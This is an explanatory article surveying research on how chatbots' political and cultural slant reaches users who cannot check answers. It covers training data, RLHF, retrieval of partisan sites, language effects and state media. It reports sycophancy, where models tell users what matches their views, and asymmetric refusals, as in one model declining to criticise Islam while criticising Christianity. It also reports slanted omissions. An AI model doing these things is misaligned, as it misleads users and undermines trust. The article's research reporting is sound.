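# How Language Models Pass Bias to Users Who Cannot Check the Answers

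## What does it mean for a model to pass a bias to its user?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini let people type messages to such a model, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a better-informed friend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users as of 29 September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

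News is still a small part of chatbot use. The Reuters Institute at Oxford bases its yearly Digital News Report (2026) on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 17% of the youngest respondents do. Only 1% of people call a chatbot their main source of news.

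A model passes a bias to its user when an answer that leans to one side moves the user's belief or decision further toward that side than a fair answer would have. Researchers call this extra movement transmission. Measuring it requires a fair answer for comparison, and most of the difficulties come from this requirement.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models learn from examples, not from rules that developers write for their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that whenever a model's output misses, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a large network, and over many rounds the output comes to fit the data. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. If the text is lopsided, the predictions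 tend to be lopsided too. Models also do worse in languages that are rare in the training text, known as low-resource languages.

Few developers publish their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the published training collections behind three models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pre-training documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios ranging from 1.7 to 1 to more than 6 to 1. The highest ratio was in a set of example dialogues for later training. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the models' stances,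 but most of the models already showed the pattern before they were trained to hold a conversation.

Bias can also enter during that later training, called post-training. Developers first show the model sample dialogues. In the next step, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Answers that match a user's views are more likely to be picked, according to earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training pushes the model towards agreement if, among the answers it would have given before this stage, those that endorse the user's stated belief earn a higher reward on average than those that don't. The direction of the resulting bias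 therefore depends on who is asking.

Many chatbots also look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents and then has the model write an answer from them. Bias can now come from the choice of documents, from the documents themselves, or from what the model takes out of them. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, isolated the last of these by fixing the documents: for every question about a US news event, the model received one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from the centre and one from the right. Across eight models, between 8% and 12% of the facts in the answers were ones that the researchers' labelling procedure had marked as slanted, and the models repeated somewhere between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts. Larger models did no better at leaving them out. (The largest had 72 billion parameters, so the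 result may not carry over to today's leading systems.)

All of this produces default slant, which appears when nobody has told the model to take a side. A company that builds a product on a model, or an experimenter, can also produce instructed slant by adding instructions that the user never sees. Experiments often use instructed slant because it is easy to control, so it is unclear how much they show about default slant.

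### Error, bias and slant

Bias is a systematic departure in one direction from a stated reference point. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and a model that sometimes answers 1867 and sometimes 1872, with no pattern, is making errors but is not biased. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been settled, and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models date from 2024 and later ones may differ, but the outcomes are an undisputed reference point.

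Slant is bias towards one side of a contested matter. It works through wording, emphasis, omission or the choice of sources, none of which requires a false statement. In an invented example, a user asks whether a rent cap in a foreign city worked. Rents for sitting tenants fell by 8%, evictions halved, applications to build new flats dropped by a quarter, and the waiting list for a flat doubled. An answer that gives only the first two facts makes the cap look like a success, while one that gives only the other two makes it look like a failure. A fact-checker would find no error in either answer. Choosing which aspects to stress is called framing, and reading the answer more carefully doesn't protect the user from it, because the answer leaves out the facts that would reveal the slant.

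Lai and colleagues give a real example in which a model was asked how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump had influenced his win in a special election for Congress in North Carolina. The centre article opened by explaining that the election was held because allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had voided the 2018 result. The model's answer opened with Trump's rally and its effect on Republican voters, and described the voided result only as "controversies related to election fraud". Some of that emphasis is fair because the question asked about Trump, so it is hard to say whether the answer is slanted. Careful judges also disagree about such cases. Five annotators who rated 594 facts for slant, with the competing articles beside them, agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A chatbot user has to make the same judgement from a single answer,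 with no competing articles.

### Why the user cannot check

Verification means checking an answer against something else, such as one's own knowledge, the original text or an independent source. Four things commonly prevent it.

The most obvious reason a user can't check an answer is that they don't know the subject. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may notice if the reply contradicts itself or says something absurd. But if the reply leaves out a warning the patient never knew about, nothing in it will show them that the warning is missing.

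Language can also prevent users from checking an answer, even when the source is easy to open. Someone who reads no Georgian needs a translation to learn anything from a Georgian newspaper report, and if the same model translates it, the translation may contain the fault they were checking for. This situation is common. In the Reuters Institute figures, 33% of people who use chatbots for news give translation into their preferred language as a reason.

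Users can also lack the cultural knowledge to check an answer, even when it is written in their own language. A Canadian can understand every word of an English account of how a Nigerian family arranges a funeral without knowing whether a Nigerian would find it accurate, forty years out of date or insulting. Independent sources exist, but the reader doesn't know which detail to look up.

Finally, a user who knows the field and reads the language may not have time to check an answer, or may not have access to the sources. The survey evidence on this is thin. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, which is roughly half of the chatbot news users. Chatbot news users were also more likely than search engine users to say that they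 clicked to verify. So people check, or say they do, when there is a link and they can read the source. A third of chatbot news users also ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, but this is a check only to the extent that the chatbot's judgement is independent of the answer in doubt.

### From an answer to an action

A slanted answer influences a user only if the user sees it, accepts it and comes to believe something different. The user may then act on the new belief. The process can stop at any step. Accepting an answer or acting on it is called reliance, and relying on a wrong answer is over-reliance. Belief shift is the measured change in what a person believes after an answer, compared where possible with people who got a different answer or none. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes belief shift from a belief switch, in which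 the person changes sides. A shift measured a minute after someone reads an answer may not last.

Most studies test one of these links and leave the others to inference. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tests only the model's answer. The researchers made models choose between two positions, then asked them for advice on the same question, and had two other models score how far the advice leaned towards the position chosen earlier. This method can show that the advice favours one side, but it cannot show that the advice changes users' views, because no users take part.

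A model can have a strong bias without measurably changing what its users decide. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after chatting with a language model, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the model's advice as more convincing and trustworthy than the human's, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts, about as strong a leaning as a test can register. Someone who had seen only that result, or only the ratings, would have expected the model's advice to affect donations.

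### How much of a shift is due to the bias?

When beliefs or estimates are numbers, psychologists have a simple measure of how far advice moves people. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Weights for AI advisers can fall in the same range. A forecasting experiment with 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a weight of 0.41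 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

In a hypothetical example, a user rates a policy at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, reads a slanted answer that puts it at 70, and then rates it at 52. The user has moved 12 of the 30 points toward the answer, a weight of 0.4. Only part of this movement is due to the slant, because a balanced answer would also have moved the user. If the balanced answer had put the policy at 55, the same weight would have moved the user 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, to 46. The transmission is the difference between 52 and 46, which is 6 of the 15 points between the slanted answer and the balanced one.

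The calculation assumes that the user gives both answers equal weight, but they may not, because the balanced answer is closer to where they started. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one earlier study in which people gave more weight to nearby advice, one in which they gave more to distant advice, and one that found no difference. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of coloured dots, and the most common pattern was averaging without regard to distance. If the user in the example had given the balanced answer a weight of 0.5, transmission would fall to 4.5 points; at 0.3 it would rise to 7.5. An experiment can avoid the assumption by giving the balanced answer to a second, randomly chosen group and comparing where the two groups end up.

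The same average weight can also come from users who respond very differently. If four users in ten adopt the model's answer completely and six ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, and the bias passes in full to only those four. The average is also 0.4 if all ten move 40% of the way toward the answer.

### Why a shared slant does not average out

A 6-point bias may be small for each person, but it matters when an outcome depends on many people's judgements together, as in an election or a market. In a large group, many of the errors people make independently cancel out. If a million people each misjudge a quantity independently, with errors that typically run to 20 points in either direction, the average of their estimates will be off by about 0.02 points. If every estimate is also shifted 6 points in the same direction, the average will be off by about 6 points, however many people there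 are.

Asking a second chatbot would restore some independence if it made different errors from the first. In Spiro's data, the errors of the three models, all from rival companies, had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with errors of similar size would shrink the typical error by 42% if the errors were independent, but by only 8% at a correlation of 0.77. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

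How alarming these numbers are depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Both results above are open to this objection. Some wrong options on a test are more tempting than others, so even unrelated guessers would agree more than a third of the time. Spiro's calculation subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, so any event that surprises everyone makes everyone's errors look alike. The models probably share a good deal, but 0.77 is not a clean measure of how much. The dispute hardly matters for users of a single chatbot, because a default slant in that model reaches all of them.

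Spiro also looked for signs that the shared bias had reached people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they were also moving towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus forecasters were also, as a group, considerably more accurate than any of the three models, so they had less reason than most people to rely on a chatbot.

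## What political slant do the answers carry?

Many researchers test models' answers for a default political slant without involving users. Nearly every model scores left of centre on political questionnaires, a common test. Other methods give more mixed results, and some of the slants found this way do not fall on the left-right spectrum.

### Questionnaires and real votes

In a questionnaire test, the model responds to political statements or proposals by choosing from fixed answers such as "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no". Researchers can then place it on the same scale as politicians or voters who answered the same questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews such studies going back to 2022. They placed dozens of models left of centre on questionnaires from several countries.

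A test that limits a model to fixed answers leaves out most of what a user would see. A model that picks "yes" when it has to choose might give a fair account of both sides when asked to explain the issue. It may also refuse to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of the questions in Barmettler's own test and was left out of the results.

Wording matters too, though researchers disagree about how much. Among the studies Barmettler reviews, Röttger and colleagues found that models' results on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, changed with the prompt, and compared them to a spinning arrow. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. If both are right, questionnaires are better for ranking models than for showing where any one of them stands politically.

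Barmettler tested whether questionnaire answers predict how a model would decide on an actual law. Switzerland suits this test because its citizens vote on several federal proposals a year and its parties publish a recommendation on most of them. The questionnaire, Smartvote, matches Swiss voters with candidates who share their views. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow band left of the parliamentary average, whichever country they came from.

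Barmettler then gave models the government's short summary of each of 48 proposals put to Swiss referenda between March 2021 and March 2026, and allowed only a yes or a no. Eight leading models gave enough answers to analyse, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20. For each model, Barmettler calculated a rank correlation between how far right a party stands and how often the model agreed with it. The correlation runs from −1, where agreement falls with every step to the right, to +1, where it rises with every step. It averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, and was higher on the referenda for all eight models. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

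Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but not the policies that would follow from them. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the models' Smartvote and referendum answers differ. Some Smartvote questions are also about concrete policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Smartvote and the referenda also cover different proposals, so part of the difference may come from the topics. Barmettler acknowledges that going from four answer options to two may have contributed too.

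The models may also have memorised the results from news coverage in their training text. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler argues that memorisation can't explain the shift to the centre, because knowing an outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that reproduced every outcome would agree with each party as often as that party won, which would favour the centre if centrist parties win more often. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but no model had more than eight such votes.

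Grok answered yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large to only 8, but neither rejected progressive proposals significantly more often than conservative ones. Looking only at the progressive proposals would have made both models look conservative. These figures are for questions in German, and some of the models answered differently in other national languages.

### Open-ended answers

Chatbot users mostly ask questions in their own words and get paragraphs back, so some tests use free-form answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes one such test, which aims to reflect realistic conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had shown less political bias in its testing than any earlier OpenAI model (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

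Free-form answers can reveal omissions that a questionnaire would miss. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises a study in which chatbots' answers about climate change stressed the responsibility of governments and played down that of businesses and investors. A yes-or-no question about a carbon tax would not have shown this.

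Researchers usually have another model grade the answers for slant, because there are thousands of them. Model graders often agree with each other. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But models share many of their errors, so two graders can agree because both miss the same slant. Individual graders also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, did not do what the user had asked.

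### Matched requests from opposite sides

Anthropic's even-handedness test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers with each other, so the grader does not need a standard for what a neutral answer looks like. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health policies. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the requests range from persuasive essays to funny stories. The grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether the model refuses.

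Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with the standing instructions their developers normally add, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic also notes that the test covers mainly US politics and only single replies to short prompts.

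An even-handedness score doesn't show which side the model favours. A model that gives a weaker answer to one side in a tenth of the pairs would score about the same whether that side was always conservatives or each side equally often. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's grading rules in several languages, solves this for refusals and hedging by subtracting the score for the "pro" answer from the score for the "con" answer. The sign of the result shows the direction of the slant.

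A stricter comparison produces much lower scores. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to take positive and negative positions on paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model grader then looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, including caveats that appear on only one side. On a scale where 100% means the grader found no difference in treatment, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, GPT-5.5 38% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. In one example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. It declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and instead offered a shorter criticism that blamed laws, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations.

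The two tests used different versions of the models, but much of the gap probably comes from the grading. Anthropic points out that the more features two answers have to share, the fewer models will count as even-handed. The scores are therefore hard to read as absolute amounts of slant. Choosing the pairs also takes judgement. Christianity and Islam have different histories, so a fair critic might not write the same essay about both, but a grader that checks for symmetry could mark the difference as bias.

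### Partisan sources behind neutral answers

OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, journalists and analysts found problems with how these sources are chosen. Chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, which partisan groups run and present as independent local newspapers.

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a Politico magazine article in which two analysts at NewsGuard, a news-reliability organisation, described an audit of seven chatbots. NewsGuard took stories that 12 pink slime sites had recently covered, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and put 168 questions about the candidates and issues to the chatbots. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of their answers. ChatGPT did so most often, at 70.8%, and Grok least often, at 29.2%.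 The chatbots mentioned that such a source was partisan in only one answer.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that the gap may have more to do with how much the left-leaning sites publish than with any political bias in the chatbots. NewsGuard chose questions that the sites had covered, so the combined 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general.

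ChatGPT cited a network of fake local news sites in 19 answers, about half of those tested, when NPR asked it about competitive races for the House of Representatives (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, NPR, 2026).

One of NPR's examples comes close to proving that an answer was slanted, though a citation alone can't prove it. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The answer may well have been accurate about what the candidates had published, but a reader who didn't know the Beacon would have had no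 reason to suspect that it covered only one candidate.

Sources can also pull answers in the other direction. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI, in 22% of its answers about the election, and that Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Werdmuller (2026) quotes these figures in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* and describes the site as an attempt to influence chatbots. Candidates also try to influence chatbots, on a small scale. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that one Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature published a question-and-answer page about himself, and that chatbots then began to connect his personal history with his policy goals. The direction of this slant depends on who publishes the pages best suited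 to chatbots, so it can change within weeks even if the model stays the same.

### A lean towards existing policy

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wynes, Shah and Milardović, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, looked for a slant towards whatever policy is already in place. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%, and presented the policy in every version both as a new proposal and as one already in force. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots favoured going ahead with the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

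In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring it. When the rule already exists and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so users who switched chatbots would probably have got similar advice. The researchers found no strong sign of the same bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

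In the turbine example, the cautious answer is "no" both times, so a general habit of saying no would produce the same result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* offers some evidence for such a habit. It describes experiments in which models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when a logically equivalent question made "yes" the better answer. A question such as "Should we keep this rule?" could help separate the two explanations, because a cautious model would tend to say yes to avoid change, while a model with a habit of saying no would tend to say no.

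Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, since repealing a rule causes problems of its own and the effects of an existing rule are better known than those of a new one. But a user who asks about a foreign country's policy may not know that the same chatbot would have argued against the policy if the country had not already adopted it. The political direction of the advice also varies by place, since this bias would favour supporters of a carbon tax where one exists and opponents where it does not.

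### Answers that follow the question

If a model tends to agree with whoever is asking, a conservative and a progressive can each get an answer slanted toward their own views. The average of those answers would look neutral, and a test that uses only neutral questions would not detect the slant.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly nine models hold their positions on 24 issues, most of them outside US politics. They first asked each question directly in three wordings. They then added an argument against the model's position, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or asked it in another language. The model's position stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues, and Mistral-7B, which is much smaller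 than today's leading models, changed its position on 19. Changing the language had the largest effect.

Some of these changes may not be real inconsistencies. One reversed question replaces "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. Other research suggests that models are more consistent than this. Barmettler cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which models kept their original position on up to 95% of topics when someone argued against it.

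Stable positions aren't necessarily neutral. All nine models' answers favored Greece over Turkey in the dispute about the Aegean islands. On five questions about China's policies, the answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek supported the government every time, while those from most of the other models usually opposed it. A Turkish user who reworded the question about the islands several times and kept getting the same answer might assume it was fair because it was consistent.

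### How often answers follow the factual record

Models do better on contested history than these results might suggest. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 events from 45 countries and wrote two short accounts of each, a factual one that follows mainstream scholarship and one that reflects a documented distortion by a government or a political movement. They asked five models about every event in 11 formats, such as a plain question, a textbook passage or a museum label. Three other models judged the answers, and by majority vote they rated between 68% and 89% of them closer to the factual account.

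Between 0.8% and 4.2% of the remaining answers endorsed the distorted version outright. Even for the worst model, that is around 1% of all answers. Omission was the most common fault overall. An answer might mention an event but leave out or soften its worst features, for instance by calling a genocide a population displacement. Grok-3-mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid. Social media posts and museum labels had some of the highest failure rates, and fact checks had some of the lowest.

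Some of the failures are factual errors rather than slant. Asked for a museum label about a Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam breach. The event in the dataset was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded. The model's answer is wrong, but it doesn't repeat the Soviet version, which dismissed the reports of radiation. The models were also small or medium-sized, and larger ones may know more history.

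However, when the request itself took the distorted side, for example by asking for a post that defends a country against "false accusations", between 81% and 97% of the answers departed from the factual account. A user who asks for a defence knows it will be one-sided, so this is closer to instructed slant than to default slant. The slant matters more for people who later read the post without seeing the request, and for users who believe the distorted version and build it into their question without realising it.

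### Slant relative to what?

Every figure above depends on a reference point, and changing it can reverse the conclusion. GPT-5.4 leaned left on the questionnaire compared with the Swiss parliament, but when compared with Swiss voters, it was on the winning side in 47 of 48 referenda.

The public's average view is a natural reference point for measuring slant on questions of values. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compares models' environmental attitudes with people's. A model with users in a hundred countries, however, can't match the public average in all of them. The average can also be wrong about facts. Suppose most people in a country think crime is rising, while police records and victim surveys both show it falling. Researchers who measured slant against public opinion would count an answer that reports the fall as slanted.

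Expert opinion avoids this problem when experts agree and the question is factual. Economists can estimate what a rent cap does to rents and to new building. They have no special authority on whether cheaper rent for current tenants is worth a longer wait for everyone else, because that is a question of values.

A written account, such as an encyclopedia entry, lets a grader look for specific omissions, but any bias in the account carries over into the scores. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own summaries, which they wrote without historians and mostly from English-language or Western academic sources.

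Anthropic's test is based on equal treatment, a standard that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. That makes it attractive for moral questions, but it works poorly where one side has its facts wrong. An answer that gave the Soviet denials about Kyshtym the same weight as the historians' account would earn credit on Anthropic's separate measure of opposing perspectives, but Ortu and colleagues would mark it down for false balance. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, so someone has to decide where consensus exists. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

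The choice of reference point also affects how much bias appears to reach the user. In the earlier example of a user rating a policy, the slanted answer of 70 was 15 points above the balanced one, and 6 of those points reached the user. If the reference point is instead an expert panel's rating of 65, the same answer has a slant of 5 points, and only 2 reach the user.

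## Why does the answer change with the language of the question?

A language model learns from text in many languages. It draws more on Chinese text when it answers a question in Chinese than when it answers the same question in English, so if Chinese writing is more favorable to the Chinese government, the answer tends to be too. When a chatbot searches for information, the results are also mostly in the language of the question, so people who ask the same thing in Persian and in English can get answers based on different sources.

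*Clash of Languages* compares the effects of language and choice of model. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, arguing for a position, arguing against it, and writing neutrally. They measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this position, and the choice of model for 12%. A user who switches to a rival chatbot for a second opinion therefore changes the less important factor. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or swap sides.

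However, the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, and came mostly from differences in how the request was worded.

### Why users do not notice

A user who reads only Spanish never sees the answer that an English speaker gets. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) points out that people can't complain about a difference they can't see, or stop using a company's model because of it. The paper adds that regulators, public benchmarks and academic audits focus almost exclusively on English, which gives companies more reason to correct a slant in English than in other languages. This is a hypothesis about incentives, as the researchers had no data on how companies divide their effort between languages.

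A bilingual user is only slightly better off. Small changes in a question's wording often change the answer even within one language, so a user can learn little about the effect of language by comparing one answer in each of two languages. Researchers detect this effect by averaging over many answers, which hardly any user would do.

### State media in the Chinese training text

The most detailed evidence on training text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They ran six studies, five of them about China. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages shared with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo,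 an app that teaches users the political thought of Xi Jinping.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, while for football and the weather it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect them.

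Companies like OpenAI don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had memorised state media. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state phrases were less predictable than the common ones, so the models were probably not just guessing the endings.

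The third study tested whether this kind of text changes answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an openly available model that had seen little Chinese, on Chinese documents. One version got scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a third got ordinary Chinese web text. All three versions then went through standard post-training in English. When asked about China in Chinese, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

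The differences were obvious after training on 64,000 documents. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text said that it is. The model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The scripted news had the strongest effect in Chinese. Among the other languages, the effect was strongest in Japanese, followed by Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

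The experiment can't show how much state media have affected ChatGPT. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents have more influence on a model. Llama 2 was also trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand articles may have influenced it much more than they would a model trained on a large part of the Chinese web.

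The researchers therefore also tested commercial models directly. They put 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so asking in Chinese does not make every answer sound more positive.

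When a model judged the answers, the gap was larger for bigger models. The judge preferred the answer to the Chinese question 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues found the same tendency with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

### Is it censorship or patriotism?

People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language even where nobody censors them. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2's answers more favourable, which gives some support to this simpler explanation.

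The sixth study helps to separate the two explanations. Waight and colleagues asked four models 134 questions about the politics of each of 37 countries, in English and in the local language. Each country was home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Sweden, the local answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical. If patriotism were the whole explanation, the local answers should have been more favourable there too.

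This is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from the others in many ways. Some, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online, which could itself affect the answers. But Iceland and Estonia, which have some of the freest press, also have small languages, so a shortage of text alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

The models in the published article are old because the paper spent almost a year and a half in review. The team has since repeated the analyses with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added models from DeepSeek and xAI. According to Good Authority, the findings held, including the link with press freedom, which the team tested on GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The team has no evidence that governments were trying to influence chatbots. Governments may have influenced the chatbots by accident while trying to influence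 their own citizens.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a different method. They presented each statement about tensions between the US and China along with its reverse, so that a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads cancelled out and was not mistaken for bias. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

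### Training text or later training?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, disagree that the slant comes from the training text. They compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. They scored the preference for China in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

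Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was trained mostly on Chinese text, but before post-training it scored −0.15, which is not distinguishable from neutral. This suggests that Chinese text alone is not enough to make a model favour China. After post-training, Qwen scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it.

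The two findings can both be true. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, which state media cover constantly, while Bladon and Bent used invented incidents in which any country could take either role. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their forced choice may miss a bias that a model has before post-training.

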